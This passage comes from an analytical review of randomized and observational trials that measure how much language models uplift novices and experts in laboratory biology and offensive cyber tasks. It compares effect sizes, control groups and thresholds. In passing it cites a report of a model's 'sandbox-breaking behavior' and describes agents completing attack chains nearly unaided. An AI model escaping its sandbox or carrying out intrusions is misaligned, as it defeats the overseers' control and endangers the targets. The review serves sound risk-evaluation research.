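Hong and colleagues ran the most informative laboratory trial so far. Novices worked alone on five tasks: pipetting, cell culture, DNA assembly, virus production and RNA measurement. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a suitable method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs before random assignment.

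The researchers took steps to prevent bias in the assessment. Two coordinators, who knew which arm each person was in, collected the samples and mixed them across arms, and the staff who measured the samples did not know whose they were. Most success criteria were laboratory measurements, such as the share of cells still alive, which depend less on opinion than the grading of a written plan does.

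After the trial, the team fitted a pooled model, which estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The corresponding ratio for questions in Zhang and colleagues' trial was about 3.4, which is above the top of this interval. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it supports the idea that AI helped less with laboratory work than with questions.

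Both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI arm rated it above any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey techniques such as sterile handling better than text does. The ratings probably understate the value of AI, because participants divided their LLM use among several models, while YouTube was a single resource. The AI arm used LLMs more often than any single internet resource. But between the second and eighth weeks, the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

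Lack of hand skills cannot fully explain the small effect. Cell culture depends heavily on technique and visual judgement, yet more than half of the control arm succeeded at it, and AI seemed to help there. The AI arm had a lower success rate than the control arm only on DNA assembly. That task requires people to choose the right DNA pieces and materials before they start, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the control arm's.

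The models thus failed most clearly at a part of the work that people could do on paper. AISI saw a similar weakness in 2025 when it tested models without human users. The models could find the individual parts of a DNA design but struggled to combine them into a complete one. Moving from a benchmark to a laboratory changed both the information people needed and the physical demands on them.

### From separate procedures to a whole workflow

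Active Site explains the low completion rate for its core sequence by the fact that the chance of finishing all the tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each one. If three independent procedures each had a 50% success rate, a novice would complete all three 12.5% of the time. If AI raised each rate to 60%, that figure would rise to 21.6%. The success ratio would be 1.2 for one procedure and 1.7 for the sequence, but the gain would be slightly smaller for the sequence, at 9.1 percentage points compared with 10 for one procedure.

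A longer workflow can therefore increase relative uplift. But the uplift becomes difficult to detect when one step is very hard and AI does not make it easier. If the third procedure succeeded only 5% of the time in both arms, completion would rise from 1.25% without AI to 1.8% with AI. The ratio would still be 1.44, but a trial would need thousands of people in each arm to reliably detect a difference of about half a percentage point.

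In the laboratory trial, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so everyone who produced enough virus had passed two of the three core tasks. Multiplying the success rates for virus production and DNA assembly gives an expected completion rate of 2.8% with AI and 2.2% without it, a ratio of 1.3. The actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, probably because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. The separate task results give little reason to think that AI made the sequence harder.

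Even this trial did not test a complete workflow. The researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so that step did not depend on the DNA participants had assembled. They also simplified the DNA-assembly task and provided a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and set up the equipment, and AI might help more or less with those jobs than with bench work.

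Forecasters seem to allow for such gaps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This suggests that they do not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

### What else differs between the two large trials

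Besides realism, participants and time limits, the trials of February 2026 differed in the features listed below.

| Feature | Computer trial (Scale AI and SecureBio) | Laboratory trial (Active Site) |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Ten people alternated between conditions, and 47 had one condition each | Each person had one condition, chosen at random |
| Unit of success | Mostly a single answer | A person's work over eight weeks |
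| Attempts | One final answer to each question | Unlimited |
| Choice of work | Researchers assigned the tasks | People chose which available task to attempt |
| Use of AI | Researchers encouraged it, and some participants had experience of evaluating models | People could use it as they wished after a four-hour course |
| Safeguards | In place | Safety classifiers off |

Some of these differences could have widened the gap between the two trials' results. Encouragement and experience with models probably raised the scores of people with AI in the computer trial. Unlimited attempts may have helped the laboratory's control arm catch up by learning from failure. Safeguards are a poor explanation for the gap, because they could only have reduced the help that people got in the computer trial, which still found the larger gain.

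A cleaner test would randomly assign people to work with or without AI, ask them to write a protocol and then have them carry it out. The written and laboratory results would then involve the same people, model and subject. Such trials take time to organise. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, between its figures for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). It sees a shortage of skilled staff as the greater obstacle, since the trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year.

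### How well the laboratory novices used the models

A common objection is that the laboratory result understates the risk because novices used the models poorly. METR accepts that this is possible. Such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it, and many people may be slow to learn. Outside developers might also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be a good way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. The computer trial partly supports the objection because its novices often did worse than the models they were using.

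Within the AI arm, heavier use did not clearly predict success at cell culture. The odds ratios were 1.39 (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) for the amount of text exchanged with models and 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) for the number of images uploaded. These intervals are wide enough that the analysis could have missed a real benefit. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would make heavy use look less effective than it was.

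The participants' conversations with the models provide a stronger reply. SecureBio and RAND analysed them and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). In one illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends both the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong method for joining them. Better prompts might have prevented some of these errors, but a novice would have had to suspect a mistake first. Hong and colleagues similarly note that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer.

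This reply makes the mid-2025 result more believable but also limits how long it will stay useful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including the correct DNA pieces and method in the same illustration. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, repeating the trial with current models could find a larger effect. If people also struggled to carry out correct advice in the laboratory, the increase would be smaller. Testing the models' advice without new participants cannot show which is true.

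How much the objection matters also depends on whom the trial should represent. Clumsy use is realistic for an untrained person who starts using AI for laboratory work, so a trial that removed it would overstate the risk. A determined attacker could practise for months, so a trial with eight weeks of work after a short course may understate the risk from that person. METR still regards the result as evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. That is a reasonable reading for novices using the models of the time.

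### Cyber puzzles, attack chains and defended networks

Cyber tasks also vary in realism. The simplest are single puzzles, in which a person finds and exploits one flaw, often to reveal a hidden piece of text called a flag. Attack chains are more realistic because people must also decide where to look next and use what they found earlier. Networks with active defenders are more realistic still, because the defenders can notice an intrusion and respond to it.

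In AISI's 2025 tests of models without human users, models did better on separate tasks than on realistic sequences. The best models completed half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also tested models on the first three of nine flags in a simulated network. Models increasingly found the first but rarely the second or third. The published results treat each flag in isolation, and completing the full sequence would have been harder.

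These figures describe models from before November 2025. AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it estimated in November 2025. Newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections, so the 2025 gap between puzzles and attack chains is a poor guide to current models. The gap also didn't measure uplift, because no people took part. When Aguirre and colleagues tested people on attack chains, the gains in completion were mostly not significant.

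Moving from biology questions to laboratory work adds manual skill and slow experiments, but moving from cyber puzzles to a full attack chain adds little of either. A cyberattacker can copy a model's commands into a computer and return the error message within seconds, and an agentic model may not need a person to do even that. If AI is less useful in realistic cyber tasks, the more likely reasons are the length of the chain and the need to choose among many possible leads.

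Failed attempts matter more when defenders are active. On a puzzle or an undefended chain, people can usually try again, so a model that suggests ten wrong commands before a correct one may still help them finish. On a defended network, any of those wrong commands could alert someone who then blocks the route. But if AI makes an attacker faster, they might reach the target before the defenders react. A model that made novices faster but more careless could therefore raise their success rate on an undefended chain and lower it on a defended one.

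## The participants: novices, technical users and experts

People's prior training could either raise or lower how much they gain from AI. A model can supply knowledge that novices lack and experts already have, so novices might gain most. But users also have to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and act on right ones. If those skills come mainly from training, experts might gain most.

A trial outside biology and cybersecurity supports the first mechanism. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested 573 consultants on data-science tasks outside their skills. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the control arm on three tasks but did not match expert data scientists. The researchers found no evidence that these consultants did better than the control arm on technical questions afterwards, once they no longer had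 access. ChatGPT seems to have filled a gap in their skills only while they were using it.

The Active Site laboratory trial offers some support for the second mechanism. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials for DNA assembly. In their last attempt, 27 of them used the wrong materials, and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did. The models did worse on poor prompts, and an experienced biologist would probably have caught some of their mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in theirs.

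### How task difficulty can decide who gains more

Both patterns can appear even if AI helps everyone equally. Suppose AI triples each person's odds of success on every task. The table below uses invented success rates to show the effect on novices and experts for an easy task and a hard one.

| Task | Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Novices | 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 points |
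| Easy | Experts | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| Hard | Novices | 2% | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| Hard | Experts | 30% | 56.3% | 26.3 points |

Novices gain about four times as many percentage points as experts on the easy task, where a ceiling effect limits the experts' gain. Experts gain about seven times as many as novices on the hard task, where a floor effect limits the novices' gain.

The two mechanisms could strengthen this pattern. On an easy task, the model's answer is usually right, and missing knowledge may be a novice's only obstacle. On a hard task, the model makes more mistakes, so the ability to spot them matters more. A trial with a single level of difficulty could therefore find that either group gains more, depending on the difficulty chosen. To learn who gains more in general, researchers need to test both groups at several levels of difficulty.

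### RAND's cyber trial

RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute included tasks at several levels of difficulty and participants with different levels of skill, but it excluded experts in offensive hacking. The institute wanted to know how AI changes the threat from less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities, which formed three attack chains. Only half the participants could use AI chatbots.

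*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) divides its participants by skill into novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants had eight hours for the challenges.

Most of the gains in completion were not significant. On the easiest chain, the gains were 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody in either tier finished the harder chains, with or without AI, though AI agents later solved every challenge.

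RAND's harder chains provide almost no evidence about which tier gains more, because they were too hard even for the technical participants. The invented example above predicts that more skilled people will gain more on a hard task only if some of them can finish it. The result from the easiest chain could mean that AI supplies what novices lack, or that AI helps everyone equally and technical participants had less room to improve.

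Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help equally at every stage. They suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If motivation matters, AI could lead more people to persist with an attack even if it barely improves their technical ability. The researchers therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

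Selection could also make AI look less useful at later stages. If AI helps weaker novices get past the first questions, the people who reach later questions will be less able, on average, in the AI arm than in the control arm. Comparing only those people would then understate how much AI helped with the later questions.

AI may also have saved time. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because these figures leave out everyone who failed, the people who finished with AI may differ in ability from those who finished without it. For example, AI may have helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, which would make the time saving look smaller than it was.

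### Testing whether two groups really differ

An interaction test is the right way to check whether an effect differs between two subgroups, because it compares the two effects directly. Researchers can easily go wrong if they instead infer a difference from finding a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other. The two effects might be almost the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

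In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues measured participants' nonverbal reasoning and tested whether it predicted success at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.95 in the control arm (p = 0.020) and 1.84 in the AI arm (p = 0.075). Only the control arm's result was statistically significant, but the two odds ratios are nearly equal, and the interaction test gave a p-value of 0.90. The data therefore provide no evidence that reasoning ability matters less when people have AI.

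In RAND's trial, novices' gain in completion rate from AI was 13 percentage points larger than technical participants' gain. The standard error of this difference combines the uncertainty in four completion rates, for the two tiers with and without AI. If the tiers were the same size, each of the four groups had about 39 people. The standard error would then be about 16 points if half of each group finished, and about 7 points in the most favourable case, in which nobody finished without AI. The difference is therefore between 0.8 and 1.8 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds might make the estimate somewhat more precise, but the trial still offers only weak evidence that novices gain more.

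The choice of measure matters here too. If 50% of novices and 90% of technical participants would have finished without AI, their rates with it would be 68% and 95%, gains of 18 and 5 percentage points. The odds ratio would be about 2.1 for both tiers, so on that scale AI would have helped them equally. If the baselines were 10% and 30%, the same gains would give odds ratios of 3.5 for novices and 1.3 for technical participants. The same percentage-point gains can therefore support either skill-levelling, in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger participants, or no difference in how much AI helps.

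Detecting such a gap would require a much larger trial. If about 30% of people in every group finished, researchers would need nearly 1,600 participants, ten times as many as RAND had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference between the tiers' gains.

Active Site's tests for moderators of success in cell culture, none of which found a significant interaction, have the same weakness.

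| Characteristic | p-value of the interaction test |
|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.90 |
| Number of YouTube searches | 0.38 |
| Earlier biology experience | 0.27 |
| Earlier experience with LLMs | 0.12 |

Hong and colleagues planned three of these tests before they knew who was in which arm, and added the one on YouTube later. They limited the tests to cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

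The trial could have reliably detected only a very large difference in effect between subgroups. If the researchers split the participants into equal halves, by biology experience for example, the standard error of the difference between the halves' log odds ratios would be about 0.68, twice the figure for the whole trial. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the odds ratio in one half would have to be nearly seven times that in the other.

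The participants were also too similar for a good test of the effect of expertise. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% of them scored 10 or less. Biology experience did not significantly predict success at cell culture, even in the control arm. This could mean that classroom knowledge is of little use in laboratory work, or that the differences among these novices were too small to matter. The result is very weak evidence about people with years of laboratory experience.

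### Experts in the trials of 2024

Two trials from 2024 compared experts with less experienced people and got results in opposite directions. Both tested models that are now far out of date.

In OpenAI's trial, the 50 experts had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and the 50 students had taken at least one university biology course. Each of the five research tasks covered one stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Experts gained more than students in accuracy (0.88 points against 0.25) and in completeness, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details (0.82 against 0.41).

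None of these gains was significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of tests it had run. OpenAI notes that a difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. But that test compares people with and without GPT-4, and comparing the experts' gains with the students' requires an interaction test. With 25 people in each of the four groups, the 0.63-point gap between the experts' and students' accuracy gains would be significant only if people's average scores varied very little within each group, with a standard deviation below about 0.8 points.

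Only the experts also had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some of them lost time to its refusals. A text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A second check, in which GPT-4 classified the conversations, found a smaller gap, with problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. The experts may have gained more because of their knowledge, their model or both, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

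Other differences between the cohorts could have affected the result in either direction. About half the students used language models every day outside the trial, while very few experts did. This probably favoured the students, although OpenAI found no link between earlier use and accuracy in its small samples. The students also had more education and experience than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. OpenAI therefore avoids drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

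The trial contains some evidence for both mechanisms. In a sample of conversations, experts asked more detailed questions, which would fit the idea that training helps people use a model. But on two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised the students to the level of experts working without it. AI can narrow the gap between students and unaided experts even when it helps experts more.

The second trial, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), took place at Meta, the developer of the Llama models, and involved 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack without AI, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. The researchers divided each attack into four phases and counted how many each person completed.

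The less experienced group completed 22% more phases with the model, and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither change was significant. The less experienced group also took about nine minutes less per phase, and the experts about two minutes less. No one in the less experienced group finished either attack, but participants in that group said the model reduced their mental effort and helped them learn faster. Experts gave more mixed reviews. One said the model was good at judging possible next steps but poor at identifying specific ways to break in. Another said it often slowed the work by offering too much help.

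The order of the sessions is a serious problem because everyone worked without AI first and could apply in the second hour what they had learned in the first. Novices usually have more to learn from an hour of practice than experts do, so practice alone could explain why novices clearly improved and experts did not. Some participants may also have rushed the second session because it ran into meetings. The researchers list both practice and time pressure as possible explanations. They could have controlled for practice by having half the participants start with AI, or by giving a comparison group two sessions without it.

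### Teams in a hacking competition

A much larger dataset comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* analyses a three-day online competition from November 2025, in which 120 teams using human-supervised AI agents and 958 teams of people without AI attempted at least one of 36 challenges. The next table compares the two groups at different levels of the ranking.

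| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed advantage of AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not listed |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

Among the strongest teams, those with AI had the largest advantage in speed over comparable teams without it, but the smallest advantage in the share of challenges solved. The competition therefore supports the claim that AI helps experts most only when the measure is speed. Weaker teams with AI solved a larger share of challenges than those without it, but took longer. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing teams with AI solved challenges 12.5% more slowly than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

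A ceiling effect explains at least part of the shrinking advantage in solve rates. The best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, but the best human team solved all 36, so no AI team could have solved more.

Teams in the competition also chose whether to use AI instead of being assigned at random, and those that used it may have had more skill, money or time to prepare. Hack The Box's skill levels come from the teams' ranking in the same competition, so an average team that got unusually good help from its AI could rise into the top 5% and count as elite. To find out whether skilled people gain more from AI, researchers would have to measure skill before anyone used it. The top groups may also be very small, since the top 5% of AI teams would be only six teams if Hack The Box ranked them separately.

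Even the overall advantage depends on which teams an analyst includes. The figure of 3.2 covers every team that attempted a challenge. Among teams that solved at least one, those with AI solved 27% of challenges and those without it solved 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. Much of the larger figure seems to come from human-only teams that solved nothing, some of which may hardly have tried. A trial that recruits and pays its participants would have few people in its control arm who hardly tried.

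The results support one part of the argument about task difficulty. On the challenges rated "very easy", AI teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%. On the "easy" ones, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. The gap fell from 23.5 to 14.2 percentage points, while the ratio rose from about 2.2 to 3.4. By Hack The Box's measure, which averages the ratios for individual challenges, the AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.89 on medium challenges and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Three challenges went unsolved by every AI team.

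### Who counts as a novice

Researchers who report a result for "novices" may have tested very different groups of people. The table below gives the main criteria of six studies, some of which use another label for their less experienced participants.

| Study | Label | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Novice | People with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques tested |
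| Gupta and colleagues, biology arm | Non-expert | People with at least one college course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject, but no completed degree in biology |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory | Novice | Employees of a national laboratory who had never worked at a bench |
| OpenAI, written tasks | Student | People with at least one university biology course |
| Wan and colleagues, cyber | Novice | Technical staff at Meta who were not security experts |
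| *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), cyber | Novice | One skilled IT professional with no experience of hacking competitions |

The entry criteria of the two large biology trials of 2026, Active Site's and Amazon's, overlap only partly. Active Site would accept someone with a biology degree but almost no laboratory experience as a novice, while Amazon would exclude them for having completed the degree. A biology undergraduate who has spent a summer growing cells in a laboratory could take part in Amazon's trial but not in Active Site's. A film graduate who has never studied biology could join Active Site's trial but has too little training for Amazon's biology arm.

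These differences arise because the trials measure expertise in different ways. Active Site limited participants' practical experience, which makes sense for a trial of bench work. Half of them came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences or technical subjects, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. Amazon wanted to represent an attacker with some technical training, so it set a minimum and a maximum level of education to exclude people with no relevant knowledge and those with a lot.

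Amazon's criteria for participants also varied between its four domains. The radiological arm required at least one college course that covered radiation, while the nuclear arm required no training. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The model may have been more useful for those plans, but the people who wrote them also had different backgrounds from participants in the other arms, which could explain some of the difference.

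Cybersecurity trials differ just as much. A software engineer with no security training would be a novice in Meta's trial, but would probably count as a technical participant in RAND's. If so, Meta's 22% gain for novices is more comparable to RAND's 5-point gain for technical participants than to its 18-point gain for novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* describes its only participant, who is even further from a member of the public, as a "novice-but-skilled IT professional".

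The definition of a novice also changes a trial's baseline, because people with more training succeed more often without AI. A stricter definition might produce a larger risk ratio from the same model and task or, if the task is very hard, leave both arms with almost no successes.

Both biology trials of February 2026 recruited novices, so expertise does not obviously explain the gap between their results. But the ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' question sets had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, while half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields. If the least trained people gain most from a model, this difference would help explain why Zhang and colleagues' computer trial found more uplift, but if training helps people use a model, the difference would have narrowed the gap. None of the trials that compared skill levels is precise enough to show which is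 right.

### Combinations that no trial has covered

The largest gap in the evidence is for experts. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned experienced biologists to do laboratory work with or without AI. They could benefit less than novices because they already have the practical skills, or more because they can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice. Active Site's trial cannot settle this because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience.

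Experts in neighbouring fields are another important group. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) suggests that they may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. A chemist, for example, may work carefully at a bench and know how to find the cause of a failed experiment, but not know how to grow cells. AI could supply that knowledge, and the chemist would already have the general skills to use it. Such a person might gain more than a novice or a specialist, and a trial that compares only those two groups would miss the effect.

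The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on biology questions worked without AI, so the comparison shows how much AI can improve a novice's performance but not how much it can improve an expert's. In cybersecurity, Meta's trial included security experts, but it used a 2024 model and had no separate control group. RAND's trial used newer models and random assignment but focused on people with less expertise.

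Attackers may also work in groups, and a group needs only one member who can judge a model's advice. RAND's 2024 biology trial used teams, most with mixed expertise, but nearly all the later trials tested individuals. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should study uplift in groups as well, because some threats come from organisations.

Some of these gaps would be easier to fill if researchers shared more information about trial participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that any trial of this kind can recruit a truly representative sample. They recommend recording as many individual characteristics as ethical rules allow, so that researchers can learn how different people use AI. If researchers asked participants in every trial the same questions about education, practical experience and use of AI, analysts could pool individual data from several trials and apply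 one definition of a novice throughout. Using individual data would also avoid aggregation bias, the error of treating a pattern across trial averages as a pattern across people.

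## The model: generation and tools

People should gain more from a better model because more of its advice is correct and because it can do more of the work itself. Small improvements in accuracy can matter a lot on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the user cannot spot the model's mistakes. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, the user gets a fully correct plan 11% of the time. At 95% accuracy per step, the user gets one 60% of the time.

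Tools improve along with models. Participants in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 could use a research mode that searches the web, as well as ordinary chat. Agent software also lets a model run commands on a computer, read the results and try again. Changing only this software can make a large difference. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of code, the best speedup was 190-fold with its standard agent software and 427-fold with an experimental version.

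Release date is a poor measure of this combination of model and tools. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025, but participants gained much more from Opus 4. The Sonnet group used an early version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released one.

A product's name also doesn't always identify the model that answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 block a request, an older model answers instead, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Participants in a trial of Fable 5.2 might therefore get their most important answers from a different model.

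### RAND's follow-up with agents

In RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, even with 2025 chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the 2026 models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. Model fees for the whole set came to less than $20.

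The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and intervened only a little, when programs stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete these challenges. Some non-technical people may find installing it daunting, but the researchers expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation.

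The tasks were the same, so a change in difficulty cannot explain why the 2026 agents succeeded where people with 2025 chatbots had failed. This is strong evidence that AI became much more capable at these tasks. But the follow-up did not randomly assign people to work with or without the agents, so it does not estimate uplift. RAND's own researchers ran the agents, and a novice might give worse instructions, stop too early or fail to notice that an agent was stuck.

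The follow-up also changed the model and the software at the same time. The table below uses invented completion rates for a hard attack chain to show three explanations that would each fit both sets of RAND's results.

| Main cause of the improvement | Chatbot, 2025 model | Chatbot, 2026 model | Agent, 2025 model | Agent, 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 5% | 90% | 10% | 100% |
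| Better software | 5% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Both needed | 5% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

RAND has results only for the combinations in the first and last columns. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people among all four combinations and a control arm without AI. The answer matters for policy because, if better software were the main cause, an old model could become more dangerous without further training.

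Other tests suggest that the models themselves account for much of the improvement. In one of its cyber test suites, the UK AI Security Institute limits how much text a model can process on each task. According to Help Net Security, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still solved nearly 100% of the longest tasks, well above the trend for earlier models. The institute expects success rates to rise further without the limit, so a model's measured ability also depends on how much computing its testers allow.

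One of RAND's agents built on progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a security finding, because an attacker could exploit a system that someone else had already partly broken into. An agent that starts with part of the work done will also look faster and cheaper than one that starts from nothing, so testers need to reset the target between runs.

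Almost nobody finished the harder chains without AI in 2025, so novices who matched the agents' results would gain nearly 100 percentage points. On the easiest chain, novices with chatbots gained 18 points. A new trial with people would show how much of the potential gain novices achieve in practice.

### Anthropic's trials from 2025 onwards

Anthropic has run human uplift trials with several generations of models, so its results offer a rare chance to follow uplift over time. OpenAI and Meta ran trials in 2024, but when the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

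The 2025 plan-writing trial is the easiest to interpret because the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups had the same task, scoring guide and control arm. Average scores were 25% without AI, 42% with Sonnet 4 (1.70 times the control arm's) and 63% with Opus 4 (2.53 times). In an earlier round, Anthropic had tested the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had an uplift of 1.53 times after Deloitte, the consultancy that graded the plans, updated the scoring guide. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

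A second series used a harder task. People with PhD-level training in biology wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make it unworkable. The table below combines figures from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. The score for Mythos Preview comes from a secondary account.

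| Model | Days allowed | Average score with AI | Ratio to control arm | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not listed | 0.40 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67, later revised to 0.61 | 1.97 | 5.8, later revised to 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | Not listed | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 0.64 | 1.7 or 2.4 | 4.3 |

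Opus 4 appears in both series, with a ratio of 2.53 for plans and 1.82 for virology protocols. This difference of 0.71 is nearly five times the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 on the virology task. Changing the task, participants and scoring guide affected the ratio far more than moving to a newer model did.

The Opus 4.5 trial also had a new control group and lasted twice as many days as the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic notes that the new control group scored higher than the old one. The published scores and ratios imply control averages of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. The ratio of assisted to control scores therefore rose by only 8%, while the difference between them rose by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33.

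The choice of control group could have changed Anthropic's reading of the result. Before the trial, the company had decided that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal of growing capability. Opus 4.5 fell just short, at 1.97, but its ratio would have been about 2.4 against the older control group. The later revision of its score to 0.61 would lower the ratio to 1.8, no higher than Opus 4's, if the control average stayed at 0.34. Graders may also have revised the control scores, in which case the ratio could have changed less.

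Opus 4.6 was newer than Opus 4.5, but the people who used it scored lower and made more critical errors. Anthropic suggests that having one day less may explain some of the difference. However, it later wrote that both groups had 16 hours to complete the task, which weakens this explanation because the extra day gave the Opus 4.5 group no more working time. Only ten people used each model, so a few unusually strong or weak participants could have reversed the order.

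Another trial compared the same two models on a different task. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours over three days designing new biological workflows, with or without AI. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those without, but scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Given the results of both trials, the two models most likely gave similar help.

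The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is cleaner. Both groups had three days and were compared with the same six-person control arm. The ten participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and the twelve with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. But Anthropic had published the Opus 4.6 figure two months earlier, so participants probably were not randomly assigned between the two models.

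One summary of the Mythos Preview trial gives the control arm's average as 0.37, while *RSP Evaluations* gives 0.27. The Mythos Preview arm's average is therefore either 1.7 or 2.4 times the control arm's. Anthropic's chart also includes the control group from the Opus 4.5 trial, so the discrepancy may come from someone confusing the two groups. Anthropic does state that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control arm.

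Anthropic also changed its standard for a notable result. For Opus 4.5, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would have been an important signal. Before publishing the Opus 4.6 results, the company lowered this to 1.8, saying the new figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview would have met the old standard but were far from meeting the new one. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a protocol with four critical failures would not work, but "below the threshold" meant different things for different models.

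Within the virology series, critical failures fell from 9.6 to 4.3, which suggests that uplift rises as models improve. On their own, the three headline ratios could suggest the opposite, because they fall with each release, from 2.53 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and 1.7 for Mythos Preview, if the control average was 0.37.

### Teams and expert exercises in 2026

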